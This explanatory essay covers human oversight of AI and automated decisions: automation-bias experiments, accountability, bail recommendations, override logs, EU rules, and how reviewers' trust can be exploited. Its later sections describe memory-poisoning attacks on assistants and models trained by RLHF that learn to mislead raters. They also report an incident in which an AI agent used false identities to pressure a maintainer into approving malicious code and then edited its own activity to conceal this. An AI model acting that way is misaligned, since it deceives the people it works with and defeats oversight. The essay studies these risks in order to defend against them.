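Much of the early evidence comes from simplified flight simulators. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students, half of whom had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events, and students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, although they knew that the instruments contradicting it were always accurate. The aid still improved their overall performance, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to 89.

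Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability on the same kind of task in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Accountability for other goals, such as speed, didn't have the same effect. So a clinic that holds its dermatologists accountable for how many cases they clear shouldn't expect them to check more carefully.

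The results for professionals are weaker. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues) found that imposing accountability on airline pilots had no significant effect on their performance, although pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found the same pattern among students and pilots, and those who felt accountable also made fewer errors. This correlation may only mean that careful people both feel accountable and check their instruments. Pilots are also already responsible for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's demand for an explanation may have added little.

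Later tests are small. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports that 52 students identified friends and enemies in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared when students were held accountable. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources with an AI agent. Those who expected to justify their strategy took more time and shared more with the agent. This suggests that they made more effort, but it doesn't show how well they would catch the agent's mistakes.

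Reminding people that they are responsible seems to affect their behavior less than making them explain their decisions. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had participants choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Telling participants that the system could make errors led them to check its recommendations more thoroughly, but telling them that the decision was their responsibility did not.

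This is consistent with the flight experiments, because the two groups faced different demands. *Check the box!* defines responsibility as the duty to do a task and accountability as the obligation to explain and justify a decision. Kupfer and colleagues told people they were responsible but didn't make them explain their decisions. An on-screen line that reads "you are responsible for the final decision" may therefore help the vendor in court, but it is unlikely to make users check the AI's output more.

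### Answering for the process or the outcome

A manager can judge a reviewer by how she reached a decision or by whether it turned out well. Suppose one dermatologist examines a mole, compares it with last year's photograph and accepts an AI's "harmless" label that later proves wrong. A colleague accepts another label without reading it, and the label is right. Judging by outcome would favor the colleague, even though the first dermatologist followed a better process.

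Judging by outcome rewards luck when there are few cases, and it overlooks mistakes whose outcome nobody sees. It works better where people see results often enough to learn from them, as weather forecasters do.

Judging by process avoids these problems but can become a formality. If a reviewer knows that the software records whether she opened the second photograph, she can open it for half a second and paste "clinical judgment" into every reason box. The record is more useful if the reason has to refer to something a colleague can check, such as "no change since the photograph of March 2025".

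A dermatologist's decisions also depend on whom she answers to. In their 1999 review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think more openly if they know in advance that they will have to explain their reasoning to someone whose views they don't know. When people can guess the audience's view, they tend to adopt it. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, likewise note that anticipating a third party's preferences can lead to worse decisions. A dermatologist who expects to explain herself to a hospital director has a reason to agree with the new classifier if he has publicly praised it.

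### When following a recommendation lowers the cost of a mistake

The best evidence from real decisions comes from bail hearings in Kentucky. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) analysed about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013. In each case, an official phoned a judge, described the defendant, and could report a risk level of low, moderate or high, based on a points checklist. The judge then decided within minutes whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail.

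In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone with a low or moderate risk level. Officials calculated the risk the same way as before. Judges could still demand money if they gave a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

Judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases, so the law should have changed very little if a recommendation only conveyed information. Albright compared cases just below and just above the cut-off for high risk, before and after the law, and adjusted for the judges who had previously ignored the risk level. The recommendation increased release without money bail by 30% to 40% in these borderline cases. Such releases also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, about whom a judge could hardly have learned anything new from the label "low risk".

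Albright's explanation is that the recommendation gave judges someone to share the blame with. In a simple model, a judge demands money bail if

chance of detention × cost to the judge of a detention < chance of misconduct × cost to the judge of misconduct after a lenient decision

Suppose money bail keeps half of defendants in jail, and misconduct after a lenient decision brings the judge ten times as much criticism as a detention does. She then requires money bail when the chance of misconduct is above 5%. If a lenient recommendation halves the criticism she would face for misconduct, her threshold rises to 10%. A defendant with an 8% risk is now released without paying, although her estimate of his risk has not changed.

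Some anecdotes fit this account. In one that Albright cites, a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for his removal after a defendant given low bail went on to commit a lethal crime. Critics complained that the bail did not match the defendant's risk assessment.

The study did not measure blame directly, however. The recommendation and the need to give a reason were also introduced together, so some judges may have followed the recommendation to save effort or respect the legislature's wishes. Saving effort probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because saying "flight risk" on the phone takes so little, but saying it does mark the decision as a departure from the state's advice.

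Setting the cut-off for recommending lenient bail was a policy choice. About 90% of cases qualified for that recommendation, whereas judges had previously released only 32% of defendants without money bail. The legislature could have used the same risk scores to recommend lenient bail for far fewer people. The people who decide how predictions become recommendations can therefore change decisions without improving the predictions.

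The recommendation also had unequal effects by race. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) estimated that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law took effect, judges had treated the two groups about equally at low and moderate risk levels. These estimates may partly reflect judges hearing the risk level for the first time, but the difference between the groups is statistically significant.

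Most of the racial gap in the recommendation's effect came from where judges worked. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less, and accounting for differences between judges shrank the gap by about 75%. A statewide gap can therefore arise even if each judge treats Black and white defendants alike. If every judge had followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail, because their risk scores were higher on average. The actual difference was 9.3 points. A state could find such a pattern in an override log that identifies the judge and the defendant's race, but not in a single statewide override rate.

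Public scrutiny can also increase agreement without improving decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examines judges who face competitive elections. Just before an election, they were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant, and their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed.

### Who gets the blame

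Experiments with mock jurors suggest that reviewers have some reason to fear disagreeing with a system. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. A doctor who followed the AI's recommendation of standard care faced less risk of liability than one who rejected it. Rejecting a recommendation of unusual care gave the doctor no similar protection.

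Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if the AI had spotted the abnormality the radiologist missed than if both had missed it. That may be fair, since the AI's finding was extra evidence the radiologist could have considered. Both experiments used written scenarios, whereas a real jury hears witnesses and receives instructions from a judge.

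A reviewer who agrees with the system may still end up with the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In a 2019 paper that The Straits Times quotes, she argues that a person in a complex automated system may be the part that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system fails.

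One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but years of reliable automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions. Software companies could put engineers in a similar position. According to The Straits Times, Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI. If a senior engineer had to approve 60 changes in a morning, she would have little time to review each one, and her signature would mainly determine whom the company questions after a failure.

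A system's design can also weaken the reviewer's sense that the decision is hers, as Cummings warns about military software in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*. She may then feel little responsibility for the decision, even though the organisation holds her fully responsible.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly can't provide the oversight required. Green argues that these policies then give flawed algorithms undeserved legitimacy, because an agency can point to the official who has the final say. He proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

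The evidence supports Green's demand for testing more than it supports a general claim that people can't oversee algorithms. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, but Allegheny County's child-welfare workers, who could open the original records, rejected many faulty scores. A law that only requires a person to be present treats both arrangements as equally safe.

An override log can be used to blame a reviewer or to defend her. Suppose a missed melanoma leads to a complaint. If the log shows only that the dermatologist accepted the AI's output after 40 seconds, she looks careless. But if it also shows that she had 400 cases that day, that the screen left out the patient's history, and that her manager had reversed eight of her last ten overrides, responsibility seems to lie with the people who designed her job.

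This reply to Elish and Green works only if someone records those conditions and the reviewer can obtain the record. An employer usually chooses what the software saves and has little reason to collect evidence against itself. An independent body could require in advance that the software record those conditions and could keep its own copy, which would also make later tampering easier to detect.

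### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed general rules on logging and oversight. Most of them cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. The Act divides the duties between providers, who develop a system, and deployers, who use it.

| Article | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation | Whether to record the reviewer's decision and reason, in most uses |
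| 14 | The design lets people understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it | How many errors reviewers should catch |
| 19 | Providers keep the logs they control for at least six months | How to use the logs |
| 26 | Deployers assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the logs they control for at least six months | How many cases each person may review |

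Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables reviewers to stay aware that they may tend to rely too much on its output, which is called automation bias. In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, people who knew about possible errors checked more, which gives this requirement some support. But in the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, clinicians followed wrong advice even after a warning that the system was unreliable.

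The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The logs must identify the people who verified a match. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU has postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

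The EU's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain important decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation may add a reviewer partly to keep a decision outside that rule. Kupfer and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that passive approval isn't enough and that the person must actively assess the case. An override log could help a court judge whether the reviewer did so, for example by showing that a recruiter rejected 300 applicants in ten minutes, which is too fast to have assessed them all.

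Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, relies more on guidance. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an executive at the database company MongoDB describes two of the regulator's documents. In its AI risk-management guidelines, the regulator urges firms to match their controls to their risk exposure and the scale of their AI use. Its Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime Framework gives more detailed guidance on how firms can authorise an agent's actions, record them and refer them to a person. Under this approach, a bank might require human approval for a large transfer to a new recipient but let an agent assemble documents alone.

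The executive works for a company that sells software to banks, but his main criticism applies to the European rules too. A bank should be able to say which risk a checkpoint controls. The industry still needs evidence on where human intervention catches serious problems and where it only causes delay.

A firm can comply with most of these rules by documenting its design, staff training and logs, without measuring what share of errors its reviewers catch. The AI Act's high-risk duties also can't have a track record until they apply. Regulators could start to build one by asking firms to test reviewers with planted errors before and after introducing a new form of oversight. A legal commentary on Mondaq also recommends manually checking random samples outside the usual queue, so that reviewers can't predict which outputs will get a closer look. It warns that an AI agent can produce far more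 log data than any team can read. A firm might meet a duty to keep logs for six months without ever opening them.

Six months may also be too short to find out whether a decision was right. A missed skin cancer can take longer to appear, and a borrower may default after three years. Six months is the Act's minimum, so a firm can keep its records longer, but data protection law requires it to justify holding personal data that long.

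### Privacy and discipline

An override log contains personal data about the reviewer as well as the patient or applicant. It may show how fast the reviewer works, when she takes breaks and how often she changes her mind. EU data protection law restricts reusing personal data for purposes incompatible with the original one, so a hospital that starts a log to improve a classifier can't assume it may also use the log to rank its doctors. If an employer uses an AI system to evaluate reviewers' performance, that system can count as high-risk under the AI Act.

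Using override logs for discipline also affects what people write in them. "I had no time to open the patient's history" would be one of the most useful entries, because it identifies a fault that the clinic can fix. But a dermatologist who writes it admits that she didn't read the history. If she expects her manager to use that against her, she will write "clinical judgment" instead, and the clinic won't learn that she was short of time.

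Small samples make punishment unfair even when catches are counted correctly. Suppose 100 reviewers each catch 75% of errors in the long run. Each quarter, their employer gives every reviewer 20 seeded errors and warns anyone who catches fewer than 12. By chance, about four of these equally good reviewers will get a warning in any given quarter, and about 15 will get at least one in a year.

Aviation has a partial solution in NASA's confidential reporting system, where pilots and other staff describe their own mistakes. NASA removes identifying details, and the US aviation regulator generally doesn't use the reports to punish the people who sent them, except in cases such as crimes and accidents. A hospital could similarly let a separate safety team read individual reviewers' reasons and give managers only department-wide results. The hospital could still reasonably discipline a reviewer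 who approved 200 scans in a minute, if it had given her enough time to read them.

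## Whether calibrated trust makes people harder to exploit

A conscientious reviewer may still face outputs that somebody chose in order to get past her. A simple argument suggests that calibrated trust should make her harder to exploit:

1. An exploiter gains when a person accepts a bad output.
2. Whether she accepts it depends on cues, such as a confidence score, the wording of a summary or the system's past record.
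3. If her trust is calibrated, these cues lead her to accept right outputs and reject wrong ones.
4. Calibrated trust therefore reduces what the exploiter can gain.

The third step is the weak one. People learn how reliable a cue is from ordinary cases. If 98% of the outputs marked "high confidence" are right, a user who gives them a 98% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated. But an exploiter looks for a bad output that will get the mark, or finds a way to attach the mark himself, rather than picking a marked output at random. The user still gives each of the exploiter's outputs a 98% chance of being right, even though all of them are bad.

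Let A(s) be the chance that she accepts an output with cue s. Then

ordinary errors accepted = Σ (wrong outputs with cue s) × A(s)

exploiter's chance of success = the highest A(s) among the cues he can attach to a bad output

Calibration reduces ordinary errors by lowering A(s) for cues that often come with errors. It also raises A(s) for cues that rarely do, and an exploiter will use those cues if he can.

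### Where to spend a hundred checks

Suppose a company's AI system recommends 1,000 supplier payments. It marks 900 as high confidence, of which 18 are wrong, and 100 as low confidence, of which 40 are wrong. The finance team has time to check 100 payments and catches 80% of the wrong ones it checks.

If the team checks all the low-confidence payments, it catches 32 of the 40 errors among them. The other 8 get through, along with the 18 high-confidence errors that nobody checked, so the company makes 26 of the 58 wrong payments. If the team picks 100 payments at random instead, each wrong payment has a 10% chance of being in the sample and an 8% chance of being caught, so about 53 of the 58 get through.

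A team that uses a well-calibrated confidence signal to choose which invoices to check, instead of checking at random, halves its ordinary errors. But a fraudster whose invoices get a high-confidence mark never faces a check. With random checks, the team stops each of his invoices with a probability of 8%. If he sends 50 and the attempts are independent, the chance that the team catches at least one is 1 − 0.92⁵⁰, or about 98%.

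The team can also divide its checks between the two groups.

| How the team spends 100 checks | Ordinary errors that get through | Chance of stopping each bad high-confidence payment | Chance of stopping at least one of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on low-confidence payments | 26 | 0% | 0% |
| 80 on low, 20 on high | 32 | 1.8% | 59% |
| 50 on low, 50 on high | 41 | 4.4% | 90% |
| At random across all 1,000 | 53 | 8% | 98% |

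Catching one of the 50 is useful only if the team acts on the others. If the team merely cancelled the payments that random checks caught, 46 of the 50 would get through on average. If it froze all payments to the fraudster after the first catch, about 11 would get through. A fraudster who needs only one large payment still has a 92% chance of getting it, so random checks protect much better against repeated attempts than against a single one. The company would do better to check every very large payment, whatever the confidence score.

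Moving a check from the low-confidence group to the high-confidence group lets through about 0.3 more ordinary errors, so the company might prefer to pay for extra checks instead. If an error costs $1,000 and a check costs $20, each extra check on a high-confidence payment prevents only $16 of ordinary loss, so the earlier rule for when a review pays would reject it. Without an attack, twenty extra checks would lose the company $80 overall. But if a fraudster submitted 50 high-confidence invoices of $1,000 each and the team froze his payments after catching one, the twenty checks would cut the number paid from 50 to about 33 and save about $17,000. The extra checks are therefore worthwhile if the chance of such an attack is above roughly one in 200 for each batch of 1,000 payments.

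These figures overstate how well random checking catches fraud, because the 80% catch rate comes from ordinary errors, and forged invoices are designed to deceive. If reviewers recognise only 20% of the forgeries they check, each attempt has a 2% chance of being caught, and the chance of catching at least one in 50 falls to 64%. The attempts may also not be independent, since a reviewer fooled by the first forged letterhead will probably be fooled by the fiftieth. The sample must also be unpredictable, because a fraudster who knows that the team checks payments on Fridays will send invoices on Mondays.

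Checking by confidence can still work against an exploiter who doesn't control the score. If a share x of his invoices get a low-confidence mark and the team checks every marked payment, the checks stop 0.8x of his attempts, compared with 0.08 under random checking. Checking by confidence therefore stops more of his attempts when more than one in ten of his invoices get the mark. How well it works depends largely on who produces the score and who can influence it.

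### Outsiders who act through an AI system

An outsider can deceive people without contacting them by planting misleading material where an AI system will read it and pass it on to users who trust the system. OWASP (2025), an online community that publishes free security guidance, included "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" among the ten risks in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, published in December 2025.

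In the presentation *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the project's leaders, explains that attackers exploit people's overtrust, using deception, emotional manipulation or fake explanations to obtain unsafe or fraudulent approvals. In his example, an attacker corrupts an entry in an assistant's stored memory. The assistant then tells a finance operator that a supplier payment is safe because "policy requirements were verified", but the verification relied on the corrupted entry. The operator approves the payment, which is fraudulent.

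The operator's trust may have been well calibrated before the attack. If the assistant had made the same statement about 1,000 earlier payments and been right about 980, she had good reason to believe it. The attacker made the statement less reliable without changing how it looked.

Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes the risk slightly more broadly, as exploiting people's trust and deference to authority to get unsafe approvals or sensitive information. An approval gate would not help protect sensitive information, because a user can type a password into a chat without approving anything.

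Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that confident, polished explanations have already misled operators into approving harmful actions. In their announcement, they cite real incidents or demonstrated attacks for six of the ten risks, but none for this one. The list is good evidence that security specialists take the risk seriously, but much weaker evidence of how often operators are misled this way.

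An exploiter can also earn trust honestly before he abuses it. Suppose a user starts with no idea how reliable a system is, treating every level of reliability as equally plausible. After n right outputs and no wrong ones, the chance that the next output is right, as far as she can tell, is

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

After 48 correct outputs, the estimated chance that the next one is correct is 98%. This estimate is sound if the next output is produced the same way as the first 48. A swindler gives 48 honest outputs to earn trust, then exploits that trust by producing the next one differently.

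In *AI Outperforms Humans at Building Trust for Online Scams*, Gross reports a week-long experiment on the stage of an investment scam in which criminals spend days or weeks building rapport before they mention money. A language model was better at building trust than a human, and 46% of participants agreed to download an app it recommended. The request was meant to seem harmless. A person who judges each request by how the previous ones turned out would have had little reason to refuse.

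### Operators who profit from reliance

The company that runs an AI system may gain when people rely on the system too much. Suppose a chatbot recommends insurance policies and its operator earns a commission on some of them. The operator also writes the confidence message, decides whether the user has to confirm a purchase and keeps the records. The user may need protection from the operator, but the operator controls all three features that are supposed to calibrate the user's trust.

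The operator could start by exaggerating the confidence that the AI displays. Exaggerated confidence made people accept more advice in the experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, and it would also help a company sell more policies. The company could even justify the exaggeration by citing the higher average accuracy in that experiment.

Steering a few recommendations would be very hard to notice. If the chatbot is normally right 94.2% of the time and the operator replaces 20 good recommendations in every 1,000 with profitable bad ones, its accuracy falls to 92.2%. Someone would need to know the outcomes of about 2,500 recommendations from before the change and 2,500 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. An individual, who buys insurance perhaps a few dozen times in her life, couldn't collect that many. A regulator or consumer group could, but only if it had access to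 the records.

CDT (2026), a US digital-rights organisation, lists 37 "dark patterns" that could appear in chatbots, meaning designs that steer people into choices that serve the operator at their expense. The list includes false assurances of privacy and obstacles to deleting an account, and it covers general chatbots as well as companion apps. CDT describes how each pattern could appear and what it might do to users, so the count of 37 doesn't show how many companies use them.

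Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) raise a related worry in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The developer of one of the most capable persuasive models can tilt a political campaign, even if both sides use that model, by deciding which positions it will argue for. Users could have perfectly calibrated trust in each factual claim the model makes and still never learn which claims it left out.

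### Models trained on people's approval

A third kind of exploitation needs no ill will from anybody. When developers train a model on people's approvals, they may reward answers that only look right, as Mitchell and colleagues warned. Let p be the share of the model's answers that are right, H the share of right answers that raters approve and F the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

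approval rate = pH + (1 − p)F

Suppose half the answers are right, and raters approve 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. The approval rate is 75%. Increasing the share of right answers to 60% would raise it to 78%. Making wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 70% of them, would raise it to 80%. Training would therefore reward the model more for being convincing than for being right.

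The comparison reverses with better raters, who approve only 20% of wrong answers. The approval rate starts at 55%. It rises to 62% if the model gets 60% of answers right instead of 50%, but only to 60% if raters approve 30% of wrong answers instead of 20%. Calibrated trust among raters seems to protect later users here, because it changes what the model learns. But the model still gets some reward for being convincing as long as the raters can be fooled at all.

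Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training on approvals. People had a few minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. After the training, the models were no better at the tasks but were better at convincing people, who accepted more of the wrong answers. Those models are now old, and people with more time or better tools might have done better. The incentive doesn't depend on the model's age, but a developer can weaken it by rewarding results that software can verify, such as whether a program passes thorough tests.

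An agent can also start deceiving people because deception helps it finish a task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a case of this in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It was trying to solve a difficult security challenge, and some of the approaches it found depended on persuading people. Its attempts at persuasion were crude, but the best current models can be much more persuasive.

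### How well people resist persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

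The debaters moved people 8.3 points towards their position compared with a neutral chat, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p, and the AI raised it by 21p.

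The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

People responded to the number of claims but could not tell which were true. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling that they had learned a lot.

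This is a problem for the third premise, because a user can't make her acceptance depend on correctness if the cues she notices have almost nothing to do with it. But the experiments don't directly measure approval decisions. Agreeing with a policy is different from approving a wrong payment, and the participants had come to have a conversation, not to check an agent's work. A finance operator who can look up an account number has a defence that the participants lacked.

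The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again five to ten months later. That offers some reassurance about elections, where voters have time to change their minds, but little about review gates, where an operator has to be persuaded only long enough to click "approve".

One possible response is to limit the length of an agent's case for approval. In the experiments, the limits on length and speed reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about 4 points. But a short summary can leave out a fact the reviewer needs, and the agent would choose what to leave out. It would be safer to also give the reviewer direct access to the evidence, such as the invoice and the supplier's payment history.

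### A maintainer who refused

In the AISI incident, a real person resisted pressure from an AI agent. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, giving them internet access and switching off some of the developers' safety filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

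In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

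In an ordinary project, support from several independent people is a reason to trust a change, and the false identities exploited that cue. If five reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a fault, and they judge independently, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.2%. But if one agent controls all five accounts, their agreement is no evidence that the change is sound. A maintainer whose trust was calibrated on honest reviewers could therefore have accepted the code for what would normally be a good reason.

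It probably helped that the maintainer could inspect the code directly rather than rely on the false reviewers' praise, and had the authority to refuse it. AISI credits human judgment and caution about AI-generated code. It also notes that a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

One refusal doesn't show how often maintainers would refuse. AISI warns that the margin was narrow in several of the cases and depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier. AISI also can't say when, or whether, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The incident is still useful evidence against the view that people are helpless at review gates, because it took place outside the laboratory and the agent was trying to deceive the reviewer.

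AISI discovered the incident when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They then examined what the agent had been doing rather than relying on its account of its work. But the monitoring was general and alerted staff only after the agent had acted, so AISI is now introducing monitoring that can block such actions as they happen.

### Alarms that people learn to ignore

An exploiter can also gain from too little trust. He may be able to get past a warning system by making its warnings so unreliable that people stop acting on them.

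Suppose a fraud detector flags 20 payments a week and 5 of them are fraudulent. Investigating a flag costs $100, a fraudulent payment costs $1,000, and investigators recognise 80% of the frauds they examine. An investigation is worth its cost if the chance of fraud is above 100/(0.8 × 1,000), or 12.5%. Here the chance is 5/20, or 25%, so the team should investigate every flag.

Now suppose a fraudster causes 80 extra false alarms a week. Only 5 of the 100 flags are now real, so investigating each one is no longer worthwhile, and the team would be right, on average, to ignore them. Its trust in the detector has fallen exactly as far as the detector's reliability, but the fraudster can now send his invoice and expect the flag to be ignored. Better calibration doesn't solve this problem, because the fraudster is relying on the team to adjust its trust correctly.

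The false alarms that Parasuraman and Riley blamed for disuse were accidents, but a deliberate campaign may leave clearer traces. If all 80 extra alarms come from the same few senders, the software can group them into one item for the team. The team can also apply functional specificity by tracking reliability separately for each type of alarm, so that a flood of false warnings about misspelled names doesn't lower its trust in warnings about changed bank accounts.

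Acting automatically on every alarm would prevent people from ignoring one, but it would also let an exploiter do damage by triggering false alarms. Sotiropoulos describes a security agent that mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack, either through its own error or because somebody planted a false alert. Other agents treat the warning as authoritative and shut down parts of the network, so the organisation causes its own outage. Having a person investigate a random sample of alarms, including the types that the team normally ignores, provides some protection against both missed attacks and false alarms.

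### Defences that don't depend on the agent's own account

In many of these cases, the person relies on a cue that the exploiter can influence. One remedy is to get the confidence score from something other than the system that produced the output. This would help even without an exploiter, because coding agents are so overconfident about their own work. People can learn to discount a system that is consistently too confident, but an exploiter has no reason to be consistent.

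Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, point out that material that manipulates an agent may also manipulate a second language model that judges the agent's actions. Suppose a planted text fools each of them 30% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail on 9% of attempts. If the judge runs on the same model and reads the same text, they may both fail on nearly 30%. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that judge models become much less accurate on material unlike their training data, which an exploiter can look for.

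An independent check is easier to build from information that the exploiter can't alter. For a supplier payment, the software could compare the account number with the one on the original contract. The result doesn't depend on how genuine the invoice looks or how it is worded. But this comparison catches only one kind of fraud, and it fails if the fraudster has altered the contract record.

Another defence is to tie each approval to an exact action. In the payment example, the operator approved a payment after reading that the assistant had verified it. The screen should instead show the recipient, account number and amount directly from the payment order that the software will send to the bank. If any of these changes afterwards, the approval should lapse. Otherwise an agent could obtain approval for one payment and make another. Sotiropoulos recommends approval for each action and strict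 limits on the tools an agent can use.

An exact description helps only if the reviewer reads it and knows what it should contain. Anthropic's testers saw the exact text of a dangerous command and still approved it more than six times out of seven. Wang and colleagues found approval prompts of this kind in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined as of April 2026. They regard this as strong evidence that people are needed, because only the user knows what she wants. They also say that approval in its current form causes fatigue, and want automatic filters to pass fewer decisions to people.

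The argument about the user's intentions is persuasive. A model told to "clean up old branches" can't work out which branches the user cares about if she has told nobody. The adoption figures are weaker evidence, since a company may add an approval prompt because competitors have one or because it shifts responsibility to the user. The figures don't measure how many bad actions people stop. Practice has also changed since April, and Claude Code now lets a classifier make most approval decisions by default.

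Approval tied to an exact action therefore suits a small number of actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments to new accounts. Random checks can cover some of the other actions. Planted errors that resemble real attacks can test whether reviewers would recognise a real one.

Finally, an exploiter may try to change the record afterwards, as the agent in the AISI incident did when it edited its earlier activity. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable. For each entry, the software computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if the data change at all:

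fingerprint of entry n = hash(contents of entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

Here, a "hash" is a function that computes a fingerprint from data, and nobody knows a practical way to construct different data with the same fingerprint. Each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before it, so changing entry 40 changes its fingerprint and every later one. An auditor who recomputes the fingerprints will find that they no longer match the recorded ones.

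Someone who controls the whole log could still change an entry and recompute all the fingerprints. The company therefore has to regularly send the latest fingerprint to a party the exploiter doesn't control, such as an outside auditor. The fingerprint doesn't reveal what the entries contain, so the auditor doesn't need to see the reviewers' personal data. If the company sends it once a day, an exploiter can rewrite at most the current day's entries without leaving evidence. The same method protects users and reviewers from an operator that wants to alter its own records.

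The log also has to contain the right facts. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends recording each tool an agent uses, the details of the request, the identity it acted under, and whether a person approved the action or the agent proceeded alone. It advises caution about an agent's written reasoning, because it is another model output and may not match how the model reached its decision.

Sotiropoulos adds that a log should record where information came from. In the payment example, such a record could have shown that the statement "policy requirements were verified" was based on a memory entry that came from an outside email. That would be useful to an investigator a month later, but much more useful to the operator on the approval screen, before the payment was sent.

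Tamper-evidence guarantees only that an entry has not changed since the software wrote it. If an agent reports a false reason for a payment, the log will preserve that false reason. The log also cannot stop a payment by itself. If a company reads its log once a quarter, fraudulent payments can go unnoticed for up to three months.
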